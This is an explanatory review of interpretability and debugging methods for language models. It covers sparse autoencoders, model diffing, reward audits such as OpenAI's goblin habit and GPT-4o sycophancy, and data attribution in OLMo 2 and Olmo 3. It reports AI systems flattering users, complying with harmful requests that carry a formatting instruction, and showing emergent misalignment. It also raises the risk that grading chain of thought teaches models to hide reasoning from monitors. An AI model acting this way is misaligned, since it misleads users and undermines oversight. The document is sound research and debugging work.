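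By inspecting latents, Smith and colleagues found a fault in the data they were using to train classifiers to recognise harmful requests. The harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a classifier could have learned the formatting instead of the harm. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for this kind of inspection. It ranks latents and shows how they relate to a classifier's predictions and errors, so that a user can look for concepts the classifier handles badly.

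### The case against sparse autoencoders

These successes do not show that a sparse autoencoder was the best tool. Wu and colleagues compared it with simpler methods on two Gemma 2 models, using sets of 500 concepts. One of the simpler methods was difference in means, the usual way to find a concept's direction, which subtracts the mean of one set of activations from the mean of another. The detection score was the probability that a text with the concept ranked above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. For steering, an LLM judge scored replies from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

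| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing the latent with labelled examples nearly closed the gap in detection, so poor labels for the latents explain most of that gap. But it did not improve steering, so a latent that detects a concept well may still be a poor tool for steering or repairing the model.

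Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels can improve steering too. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users had already tagged with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and on few others. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several of the site's forums, steering with these latents roughly matched the reference score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but prompting still did better.

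Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison favours the latents, because they kept only the 50 best matches and took the LoRA score from *AxBench*, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, so some of the concepts were probably easier. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for checking what a latent represents than for running a product.

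Smith and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on a more practical task, detecting harmful requests, and compared them with a linear probe, which learns a single direction from labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A single latent could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it did noticeably worse on the new jailbreaks. Because of these results, the team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, though they still thought the method was promising for exploring unexplained failures. Even the formatting fault may not have required an autoencoder. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, achieved similar results with simpler methods when looking for misleading patterns and poor data.

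A deeper objection is that the latents may not be the concepts the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues built autoencoders with some parts fixed or restricted at random values. On real activations, these scored about as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well descriptions by people or models explained the latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits. Good scores on these tests therefore do not prove that an autoencoder has found meaningful latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reviews related evidence, including Paulo and Belrose's finding that only about 30% of latents recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start.

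Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost only the most common directions. This is a serious limitation for debugging because the concept behind a rare, severe error may have no latent.

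Adding the directions for the toxic persona and provocative latents changed the model's behaviour, and that result holds whether or not these latents are the model's true concepts. In their case studies, Dupre la Tour and Mossing also compared the effects with those of randomly chosen latents. The explanations in terms of personas are less certain, since another autoencoder might divide the same activations differently. A sparse autoencoder is most useful when the developer does not know what to look for. When the developer already knows the concept and has labelled examples, a probe or difference in means uses fewer resources and usually works better.

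### Other ways to compare versions

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can compare two versions of one model, but not two models with different architectures, because their activations do not correspond. A crosscoder learns one set of latents shared by both models and gives each latent a separate direction in each model. A latent with a strong direction in one model and almost none in the other may explain a difference between them. Ordinary crosscoders tend to find shared latents, so Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some latents for each model.

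Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. One latent reserved for Qwen represented agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and steering with it switched censorship of sensitive topics on and off. Steering with a latent reserved for Llama made that model assert American superiority. They found both latents without searching specifically for political bias. In tests with known answers, reserving latents uncovered more of the real differences but usually produced more false alarms, which they accept because missing a difference is worse in a safety audit.

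Many differences between models can be found without looking inside them. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts and had a language model describe how each pair of replies differed. They then grouped similar descriptions and had a language model summarise each group. For comparison, they passed the replies through another model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for latents that were active more often on one model's replies than on the other's. The two methods predicted differences on new prompts about equally well.

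Both methods detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but only the first detected that its average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Both also showed that the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. A count confirmed the increase, from 0.7% of replies to 13.9%.

Neither method could find a bias that did not show in the model's replies. Kempf and colleagues tested a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Few of the 1,000 prompts called for a reply that would reveal this assumption, and the methods detected only side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption.

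*Diff Mining* (2026) presents a method that falls between these two approaches. It compares the scores that two versions of a model give to every possible next token, including tokens that neither version would write, and counts which tokens' scores most often change the most. These small shifts can reveal what a model learned from fine-tuning, even on text unrelated to the behaviour. The method needs both models' scores but no sparse autoencoder, and it found hidden training objectives in some difficult cases where an earlier method had failed.

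## Tracing a failure to a reward signal

Finding a latent behind a failure doesn't explain why training strengthened it. If the developers used reinforcement learning, a reward signal may have given higher scores to outputs with the unwanted trait. Developers usually combine several reward signals, each with its own weight, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and how much users like a reply. Any of these signals can favour something nobody intended. OpenAI has published accounts of two such cases, a mostly harmless one involving goblins and a harmful one involving flattery.

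### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model was using the creatures in metaphors, and the increases did not look alarming at the time.

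With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, the creatures became much more common. This time the team looked at which personality users had selected for ChatGPT. One option, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the relative rates:

- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7
- Everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34

The ratio between them is about 78, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblins as the average response elsewhere.

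The system prompt for Nerdy told the model to use language playfully and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might produce some mentions of goblins without any special training. But the mentions had increased from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in its personality training was amplifying them.

### The reward audit

A reward audit checks whether a reward signal gives higher scores to outputs with a certain trait. During reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to the same task. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. Comparing answers within a task controls for its difficulty. If the words appeared mostly in answers to easy tasks, those answers would score higher on average even if the words had no effect on the score.

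The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. A signal unaffected by these words should do so in about half. The percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how such a difference changes a model. They analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning that raises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. From their result, the odds that an answer has the trait change as follows:

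odds after training = odds before × m₁/m₀

Here r is the reward, β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β·r) over the answers with and without the trait. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, every such answer scores one point more than the others, and β is 2. Training then multiplies the odds of a goblin by e², or about 7.4, so about seven answers in 1,000 will mention one.

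When β is small, the trait spreads if answers with it score higher on average, but when β is large, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose 99% of goblin answers score 0 and 1% score 10, while other answers all score 1. The goblin answers have a lower average, so they become rarer at β = 0.1, but at β = 1 their odds rise about 80-fold. An audit should therefore check the highest scores as well as the average.

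Shapira and colleagues also audited several public reward models for flattery. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. The team then had a model write several new replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. On questions where agreeing replies had scored higher in the audit, the selected reply agreed with the user more often as the number of candidates grew, while on the other questions it agreed less often. The audit scores therefore predicted the direction of the change, although this test did not retrain the model.

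### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy system prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins in other conversations. To find out why, the team tracked these mentions during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, so mentions could become more common without the prompt and still be much rarer than with it. For example, a fivefold increase might take the rate from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100 with the prompt, and from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 without it. The model uses the same weights in both settings, so a reward in one can change its behaviour in the other.

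Reusing a model's outputs as training data can strengthen the habit further. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, and the model starts to mention goblins more often. Some of its answers are then used for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model still more likely to use the word. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and also too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

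### Repairs that came too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. If responses that would have used Nerdy instead mentioned goblins at the ordinary rate, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out examples with creature words.

GPT-5.5 had already started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside Nerdy. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures. It also published a command that lets users run Codex without that instruction.

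Shortly before OpenAI explained the cause, an outside tester looked for the goblin habit and hardly found it. The post *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes short questions put to five GPT models, ten times each. In two word games without a system prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in none, the reverse of what people were seeing in real use. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced goblins in only two of 50 replies. These tests could easily have missed the habit, although the tester took the results as evidence against a cause in reinforcement learning. The habit appeared mainly in metaphors, and a one-word answer leaves no room for a metaphor. Ten replies are also too few, because ten without a goblin only rule out rates above about 26% with 95% confidence.

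### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of memory, more recent data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

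A small calculation shows how a new signal can do this. Suppose an honest reply scores one point more than a flattering reply on the primary reward, but two points less on user ratings. If ratings have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the honest reply leads by

(1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w

Once w exceeds one-third, training favours the flattering reply, even though the primary reward is still higher for the honest one. User ratings may be especially prone to this problem. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because people tend to prefer replies that match their own beliefs.

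OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version liked it. But training had just rewarded the model for getting good ratings, so an A/B test based partly on the same ratings was unlikely to reveal problems with those ratings.

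Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because of positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and describe a clearer warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and too lavish with praise. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

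By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

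OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests, promised to give more weight to hands-on testers' judgments, and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

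### From a suspect reward to a proven cause

Both investigations started with complaints and worked back to a reward. Combined with the goblin audit, they suggest a procedure for similar cases:

1. Find out when the failure became more common, and in which versions and settings.
2. List the reward signals that applied there or had recently changed.
3. For each signal, compare the scores of outputs with and without the failure on the same task.
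4. Check whether the failure also increased where the signal did not apply.
5. Train two models that differ only in the suspect signal, and compare how often each one fails.

OpenAI did not report the last step in either account, so the causes remain likely but unproved. In the goblin case, answers with creature words may also have been more playful, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. An easy test would be to replace "goblin" with an ordinary word and score the answer again. Even if the word itself raised the score, other parts of training could have contributed to its spread. GPT-5.5's use of "goblin" could have come from the reward, the reused outputs or both.

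The evidence about GPT-4o is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", changed several things at once in the update, and published no comparison of reward scores like the one for goblins. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams blamed giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked. That may have contributed, but the March version was already too flattering, so the new reward added in April cannot be the whole cause.

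Meta has published a controlled comparison, which both accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward signal that predicted whether a user would react to a reply with "Love", a heart emoji. They trained three versions of a Llama model, changing only the weight on this signal, and tested each on at least a million real prompts.

| Weight on the Love signal | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
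|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye in every reply, even when the user had given no sign of leaving. Its helpfulness score also fell by 16%. Han and colleagues traced the goodbyes to the feedback data. Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The model learned to say goodbye even when the conversation wasn't ending. Because only the weight differed, this comparison is much stronger evidence of a cause than a behavior becoming more common after an update that changed many things.

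Each training run took one to two days on 256 processors, which is expensive but something a large company can afford. OpenAI has retrained a model to investigate another mistake in its rewards. It had accidentally let some of the models that assign rewards read the chain of thought of the models in training, which could teach the models in training to hide their reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its measure of how well the reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

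### Failures without a telltale word

Mentions of goblins are easy to find with a text search. *the goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary on the case, argues that most side effects of a reward, such as a change in how often a model uses its tools or how confident it sounds, will be harder to notice. An auditor who does not know which trait to look for cannot separate the outputs that have it from those that don't.

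*RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations for why a reward model scored one response above another, then discards those that fail counterfactual checks. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six traits that one public reward model seemed to favour. These traits could make a response look more complete, professional or credible without making it better. Further training on data built from such findings made three reward models more resistant to superficial cues and largely preserved their general ability to judge responses.

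Developers may also want to correct a useful reward instead of removing it. For flattery, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing it. When m₁ is larger than m₀, the developer subtracts

λ = (1/β)·log(m₁/m₀)

from the reward of every reply that agrees with a user's false belief. This divides m₁ by exactly the factor by which it exceeded m₀, so the odds of agreement stay where they were before training. The team has not tested how well this preserves the other benefits of training. It also depends on a program that can recognise agreement, and the model may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns of another side effect, in which correcting a single bias redirects the pressure of training towards others. A developer who penalises flattery should therefore repeat the audit for traits such as length, politeness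 and hedging.

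## Tracing a failure to training examples

A reward audit needs a separate signal that scores the model's outputs, and supervised fine-tuning and the usual form of preference training don't have one. A developer who suspects one of these stages has to look for the cause among the training examples, often hundreds of thousands of them. Data attribution means estimating which of these examples caused a behaviour.

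The most direct way to find which training examples cause a failure would be to retrain the model without each example in turn and check whether the failure is still there. That would take too many training runs to be practical. Researchers instead rank the examples using an estimate that takes less compute, then retrain a few times to check whether the top-ranked examples contribute to the failure.

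### Four ways to rank examples

Influence functions, a tool from classical statistics, estimate the effect of retraining without doing it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the derivation. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Suppose that one example z counts for slightly more than the rest. Training then minimises

average loss + ε·L(z)

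where L(z) is the loss of z and ε is the small extra emphasis on it. At the best θ, the gradient of this sum is zero. Differentiating that condition gives the rate at which the best θ moves as ε grows from zero:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss of z changes with each of the model's weights. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse means that the weights move furthest where the loss is flattest. To get from weights to behaviour, researchers pick a measurable quantity f, such as the average log-probability of a set of bad replies, and multiply by its gradient:

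influence of z = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive result predicts that the bad replies become more likely when z counts for more. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n.

For example, if a model has a single weight, with H = 2, ∇f = 3 and ∇L(z) = −0.4, the influence of z is 0.6. With 1,000 training examples, removing z should lower the log-probability of the bad replies by 0.0006, which makes them 0.06% less likely. Removing 100 similar examples should make them about 6% less likely.

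For a real model, H is far too large to store, so researchers approximate it, often with a method called EK-FAC. The derivation also assumes that there is a single best θ and that training reached it, and neither is true of language models.

Gradient similarity saves work by leaving out H. If f is the log-probability of a bad reply, the score becomes

∇L(bad reply) · ∇L(z)

A training example scores high when the weight change that makes it more likely also makes the bad reply more likely. LESS, which uses this type of score, also accounts for how the training algorithm scales its steps, and it averages the scores from several checkpoints.

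Activation similarity needs no gradients. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in a study of OLMo 2 for Goodfire, developed a version for preference training that compares two differences:

b = a(bad reply) − a(good reply)

d = a(accepted response) − a(rejected response)

Here a is the average of the activations over a reply's tokens, at one layer of the model as it was before preference training. The score of a training pair is the cosine similarity of b and d:

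score = (b · d) / (|b| × |d|)

The score is 1 if the two differences point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A high score means the accepted response differs from the rejected one in the same way the bad reply differs from the good one.

The simplest method is to have an LLM judge read every training example and score it against a description of the failure. For a preference pair, the score can be the toxicity of the accepted response minus that of the rejected one. However, the score is based only on the example's apparent content, and a model may learn something else from it.

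### Checking a ranking

Researchers can test these methods on facts that a model can only have learned from known training documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that a function always returns the same value, and checked whether each method found the documents from which the model learned a given fact.

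The gradient-based methods did worse when more documents taught the same fact. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them, and the share EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. TRAK found almost none when the data also contained irrelevant documents worded like the test question. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts had distinctive names.

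Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document drowns them out. The usual loss adds to the problem. For a token that the model predicts with probability p,

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

Under the cross-entropy loss, a token with p = 0.99 contributes only 1% of the gradient it would contribute under the negative log-odds. After training, the tokens that state a fact may be the ones the model predicts confidently. Yu and colleagues switched to the negative log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these two changes, simple gradient similarity found 100% of the correct documents in one test, up from 1%.

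Those tests involve one-word answers with known sources. For a real failure, nobody knows the responsible examples in advance, so the decisive test is still to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain from the same starting point and measure the failure again. In preference training, the developer can also swap the accepted and rejected responses in a pair.

The developer then does the same with an equal number of randomly chosen examples. A model trained on less data may learn less of everything, including the failure, and two training runs can differ by chance. The developer can conclude that the top-ranked examples helped cause the failure only if changing them reduces it clearly more than changing the random ones.

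### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

OLMo 2's developers built its preference data with an automated process. For each prompt, they collected responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded response became the accepted one, and a response picked at random from the rest became the rejected one. This produced 378,341 pairs.

Xiao and Aranguri first searched for changes in behaviour without choosing any in advance. They took random samples of real user prompts and training pairs, calculated the similarity score for every combination, and clustered prompts and pairs with similar scores. Some clusters reflected harmless changes. For example, after preference training the model used bold type about six times as often and gave longer replies to greetings.

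Another cluster contained harmful requests that the model had refused before preference training but answered afterward. Some included a harmless instruction about format, such as a 50-word limit on a message that spreads lies about a competitor. Without such an instruction, the model still refused. The cluster also included general harmful requests. Goodfire does not claim that clustering alone would have identified the trigger.

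To trace the failure, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept 150 where the model gave a harmful reply only after preference training and only with a formatting instruction. They averaged the activation differences for these prompts into one direction. Steering the model from before preference training with this direction raised harmful replies from 0% to 29% on prompts with a formatting instruction, and had little effect on prompts without one. One of the top-ranked training pairs came from a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The accepted response complied and the rejected one refused.

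They then changed the data, retrained the model, and tested each version on 120 real prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction, sampling 100 replies per prompt. The model trained on the original data gave harmful replies 7.63% of the time.

| Ranking method | Remove 3,000 pairs | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Relabel 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
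| Gradient similarity (LESS) | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Activation similarity | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| LLM judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |

Almost every targeted removal clearly beat random removal, so the rankings found pairs that contributed to the failure. Which method is best is less certain, because a difference of less than a point between two methods may be due to chance. The results for random removal range from 6.67% to 8.18%, although the stated margin of error for each is about half a percentage point. That margin covers the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs.

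Some of relabelling's apparent advantage over removal may not depend on which pairs are relabelled, because random relabelling also reduced harmful replies, to 4.96%. Reversing 8% of all pairs probably weakens everything that preference training teaches. Removing the pairs that activation similarity ranked highest cut the rate of harmful replies by 57% compared with removing the same number at random, and relabelling them cut it by 67% compared with random relabelling.

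Relabelling also reduced some of the model's abilities. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 72.5% to 68.2%, and it refused 11.2% of safe prompts that look risky, up from 6.8%. Random relabelling did about the same damage. Removing 30,000 pairs left the mathematics score unchanged, while refusals of safe prompts rose to 9.2%, an increase that could be due to chance.

Xiao and Aranguri also looked at which of the 20 source models had written the most suspect responses. Dropping every pair with a response from the four worst models reduced harmful replies to 1.17% with no loss in mathematics. For this test, they ranked each pair by its closest match to any of the 150 prompts, instead of its match to their average. The repair discarded many pairs that were not among the most suspect. The four models had written the accepted response in 92,622 pairs, about a quarter of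 the data, but at most 1.44% of any one model's accepted responses were among the 3,000 most suspect. The published results include no comparison with dropping four models chosen at random.

Ranking all the pairs by activation similarity cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for gradient similarity and $500 for the LLM judge. The $30 does not include finding the 150 prompts. For that, two versions of the model each answered 8,000 candidate prompts 100 times with a formatting instruction and 100 times without it, producing 3.2 million replies in total. Gradient similarity used the same 150 prompts, while the judge needed only a description of the failure.

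### Ranking by a concept

Ranking training examples by their influence on particular bad replies can pick up examples related only to the replies' incidental content. In an example from Kowal and colleagues, a model recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions linked this reply to training examples about legal terms and tax relief. The team's method, Concept Influence, linked it to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

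Concept Influence changes what f measures. Instead of the probability of a reply, f is v · a, the strength of a concept's direction v in the activations. The direction can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Leaving out the Hessian and making some further approximations gives a much cheaper score for a training example:

v · (a(training response) − a(model's own response))

This difference is high when the training response shows more of the concept than the model's own response to the same prompt. The fastest version leaves out the model's own response and uses only v · a(training response). For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, the difference took 142 and the fastest version took 57.

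Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on fine-tuning data that causes emergent misalignment. Half of each dataset was harmless and half contained bad medical advice, extreme opinions, insecure code or wrong mathematics. They removed the top-ranked examples, retrained, and had an LLM judge score how "evil" the model's replies were. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The versions that use less compute did well when the training topic resembled the test questions, but the one that uses the least sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where the errors don't look evil.

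Another experiment used a real dataset of human-written conversations, 2% to 3% of them toxic. Training on all of it raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples ranked safest by the method that needed the least compute gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Part of this benefit may come from using less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of training.

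### Predicting what preference data will teach

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) presents a method for finding bad examples before training rather than after a failure. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results because it is building the method into Silico, a platform it sells to model developers.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe the method in detail. They run a sparse autoencoder on the accepted and rejected responses and cluster latents that tend to be active together. They also group training pairs whose responses involve similar concepts. For each pair, u measures how much more often a cluster of latents is active in the accepted response than in the rejected one. The prediction for a group of pairs is

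Δ = (average u in the group) − (average u in all other pairs)

A positive value means that the preference labels in this group favour the concept more than those in the rest of the data do. Subtracting the average for other pairs corrects for general differences, such as accepted responses being longer than rejected ones.

The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3, and compared the predictions with the changes in the model's replies. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different clusters changed (R² = 0.9). For changes limited to particular kinds of prompt, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data, R² was 0.58. The prompts for this comparison also came from Dolci, so the predictions may be less accurate for other kinds of conversation.

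The search found several behaviours that nobody had meant to teach. Some pairs rewarded compliance with harmful requests presented as fiction, and training on Dolci made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Others rewarded praising users who asked nonsensical physics questions, or including long lists of links in answers on sensitive topics. Goodfire found that the links were almost always invented. One cluster consisted of stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die, which no developer would have written a test for.

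To test the repairs, Bhalla and colleagues planted a fault by adding goblins to 5% of the SFT examples and 5% of the preference pairs. The model then mentioned goblins in about half its replies on a set of standard tests. They tried four repairs during preference training: removing the relevant tokens, subtracting a penalty from the reward, steering the model, and adding a prompt that asked for goblins so that the model would not learn to mention them unasked. All four greatly reduced the mentions. Goodfire presents this test as proof that it can both find and fix a fault. But in the paper, the team built a direction for goblins from separate examples before trying the repairs, so the test is better evidence that the team can fix a fault than that it can find one.

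The repairs worked less well on faults that nobody had planted. They only partly reduced the invented links, and the reduction in physics flattery was small enough to be due to chance. The model already flattered users before preference training, and the data contained few other clear examples of flattery to help separate it from ordinary helpfulness. Removing the fish stories left the model still somewhat inclined to write them, and Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the earlier SFT data.

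Tracing the behaviour back this far was possible only because Olmo 3's training data is public. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that developed the model, adds that linking a change in behaviour to particular examples required access to individual accepted and rejected responses.

### When removing examples changes nothing

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee report that removing training examples often has no effect. They tried to remove seven behaviors that appeared in Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal in politics, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

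To reduce the compute needed for retraining, the researchers took the 7-billion-parameter model from before supervised fine-tuning and trained it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the original data. For each habit, they ranked the examples with EK-FAC, activation similarity, a probe and an LLM judge, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

Removing the top-ranked 10% of training examples rarely worked better than removing a random 10%, except for refusals. Phrases like "your feelings are valid" appeared in only about 0.2% of the examples, yet removing the top 10% did not make the model use them less. Filtering with one probe seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, but the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant and showed little of any behavior.

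Poor rankings cannot explain all of this, because two of the tests did not use a ranking. In one, Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems. Most of the habits still appeared, including the liberal lean and the presentation of both sides, though bold type and validating feelings were less common. Refusals did not increase until the team added back the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. In the other, they deleted every bold marker from the training data, but the retrained model used bold in as many replies as before.

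They also ran a positive control, a test on a failure with a known source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations, and had each method choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Ranking method | Harmful examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.94% |
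| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation similarity | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The same methods can therefore remove a failure when a distinct set of examples causes it. The control also shows why a method should be judged by retraining the model rather than by counting the harmful examples it removes. EK-FAC removed more of these examples than activation similarity did, but the model retrained after its filtering gave about twice as many misaligned replies.

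The main experiment was a reduced version of real training. The quickly trained model gave usable answers as an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3. The judge's rankings may also have suffered because its instructions were to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference.

### Why the results differ

In the cases where removing training examples worked, a limited set of examples had taught the model something it hardly did before. OLMo 2 almost never complied with harmful requests before preference training, and particular preference pairs then rewarded it for complying. The financial advice in the positive control was just as distinct.

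Most of the habits in the Olmo 3 experiment were different, because the model could already show them before fine-tuning. Its earlier training had included instructions and worked reasoning. When Rosser and Lee made the version from before fine-tuning begin its reasoning with "Okay", several of the habits became about as common as after fine-tuning. They suspect that these habits belong to an assistant character the model has already learned, and that almost any assistant-style data, even answers to coding problems, brings out the whole character. If so, no small group of examples is responsible, and the examples left after removing some would still have the same effect.

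This explanation fits refusals, since neither "Okay" nor coding data produced them and filtering worked. It fits validating feelings less well, because filtering failed even though further tests suggested that fine-tuning had taught the model this habit. When the team started from an even earlier checkpoint, removing the top 10% of examples reduced the habit somewhat more.

To check for this problem before ranking the training examples, a developer can fine-tune the same starting model on unrelated data, such as code. If the failure still appears, removing a few suspect examples is unlikely to help.

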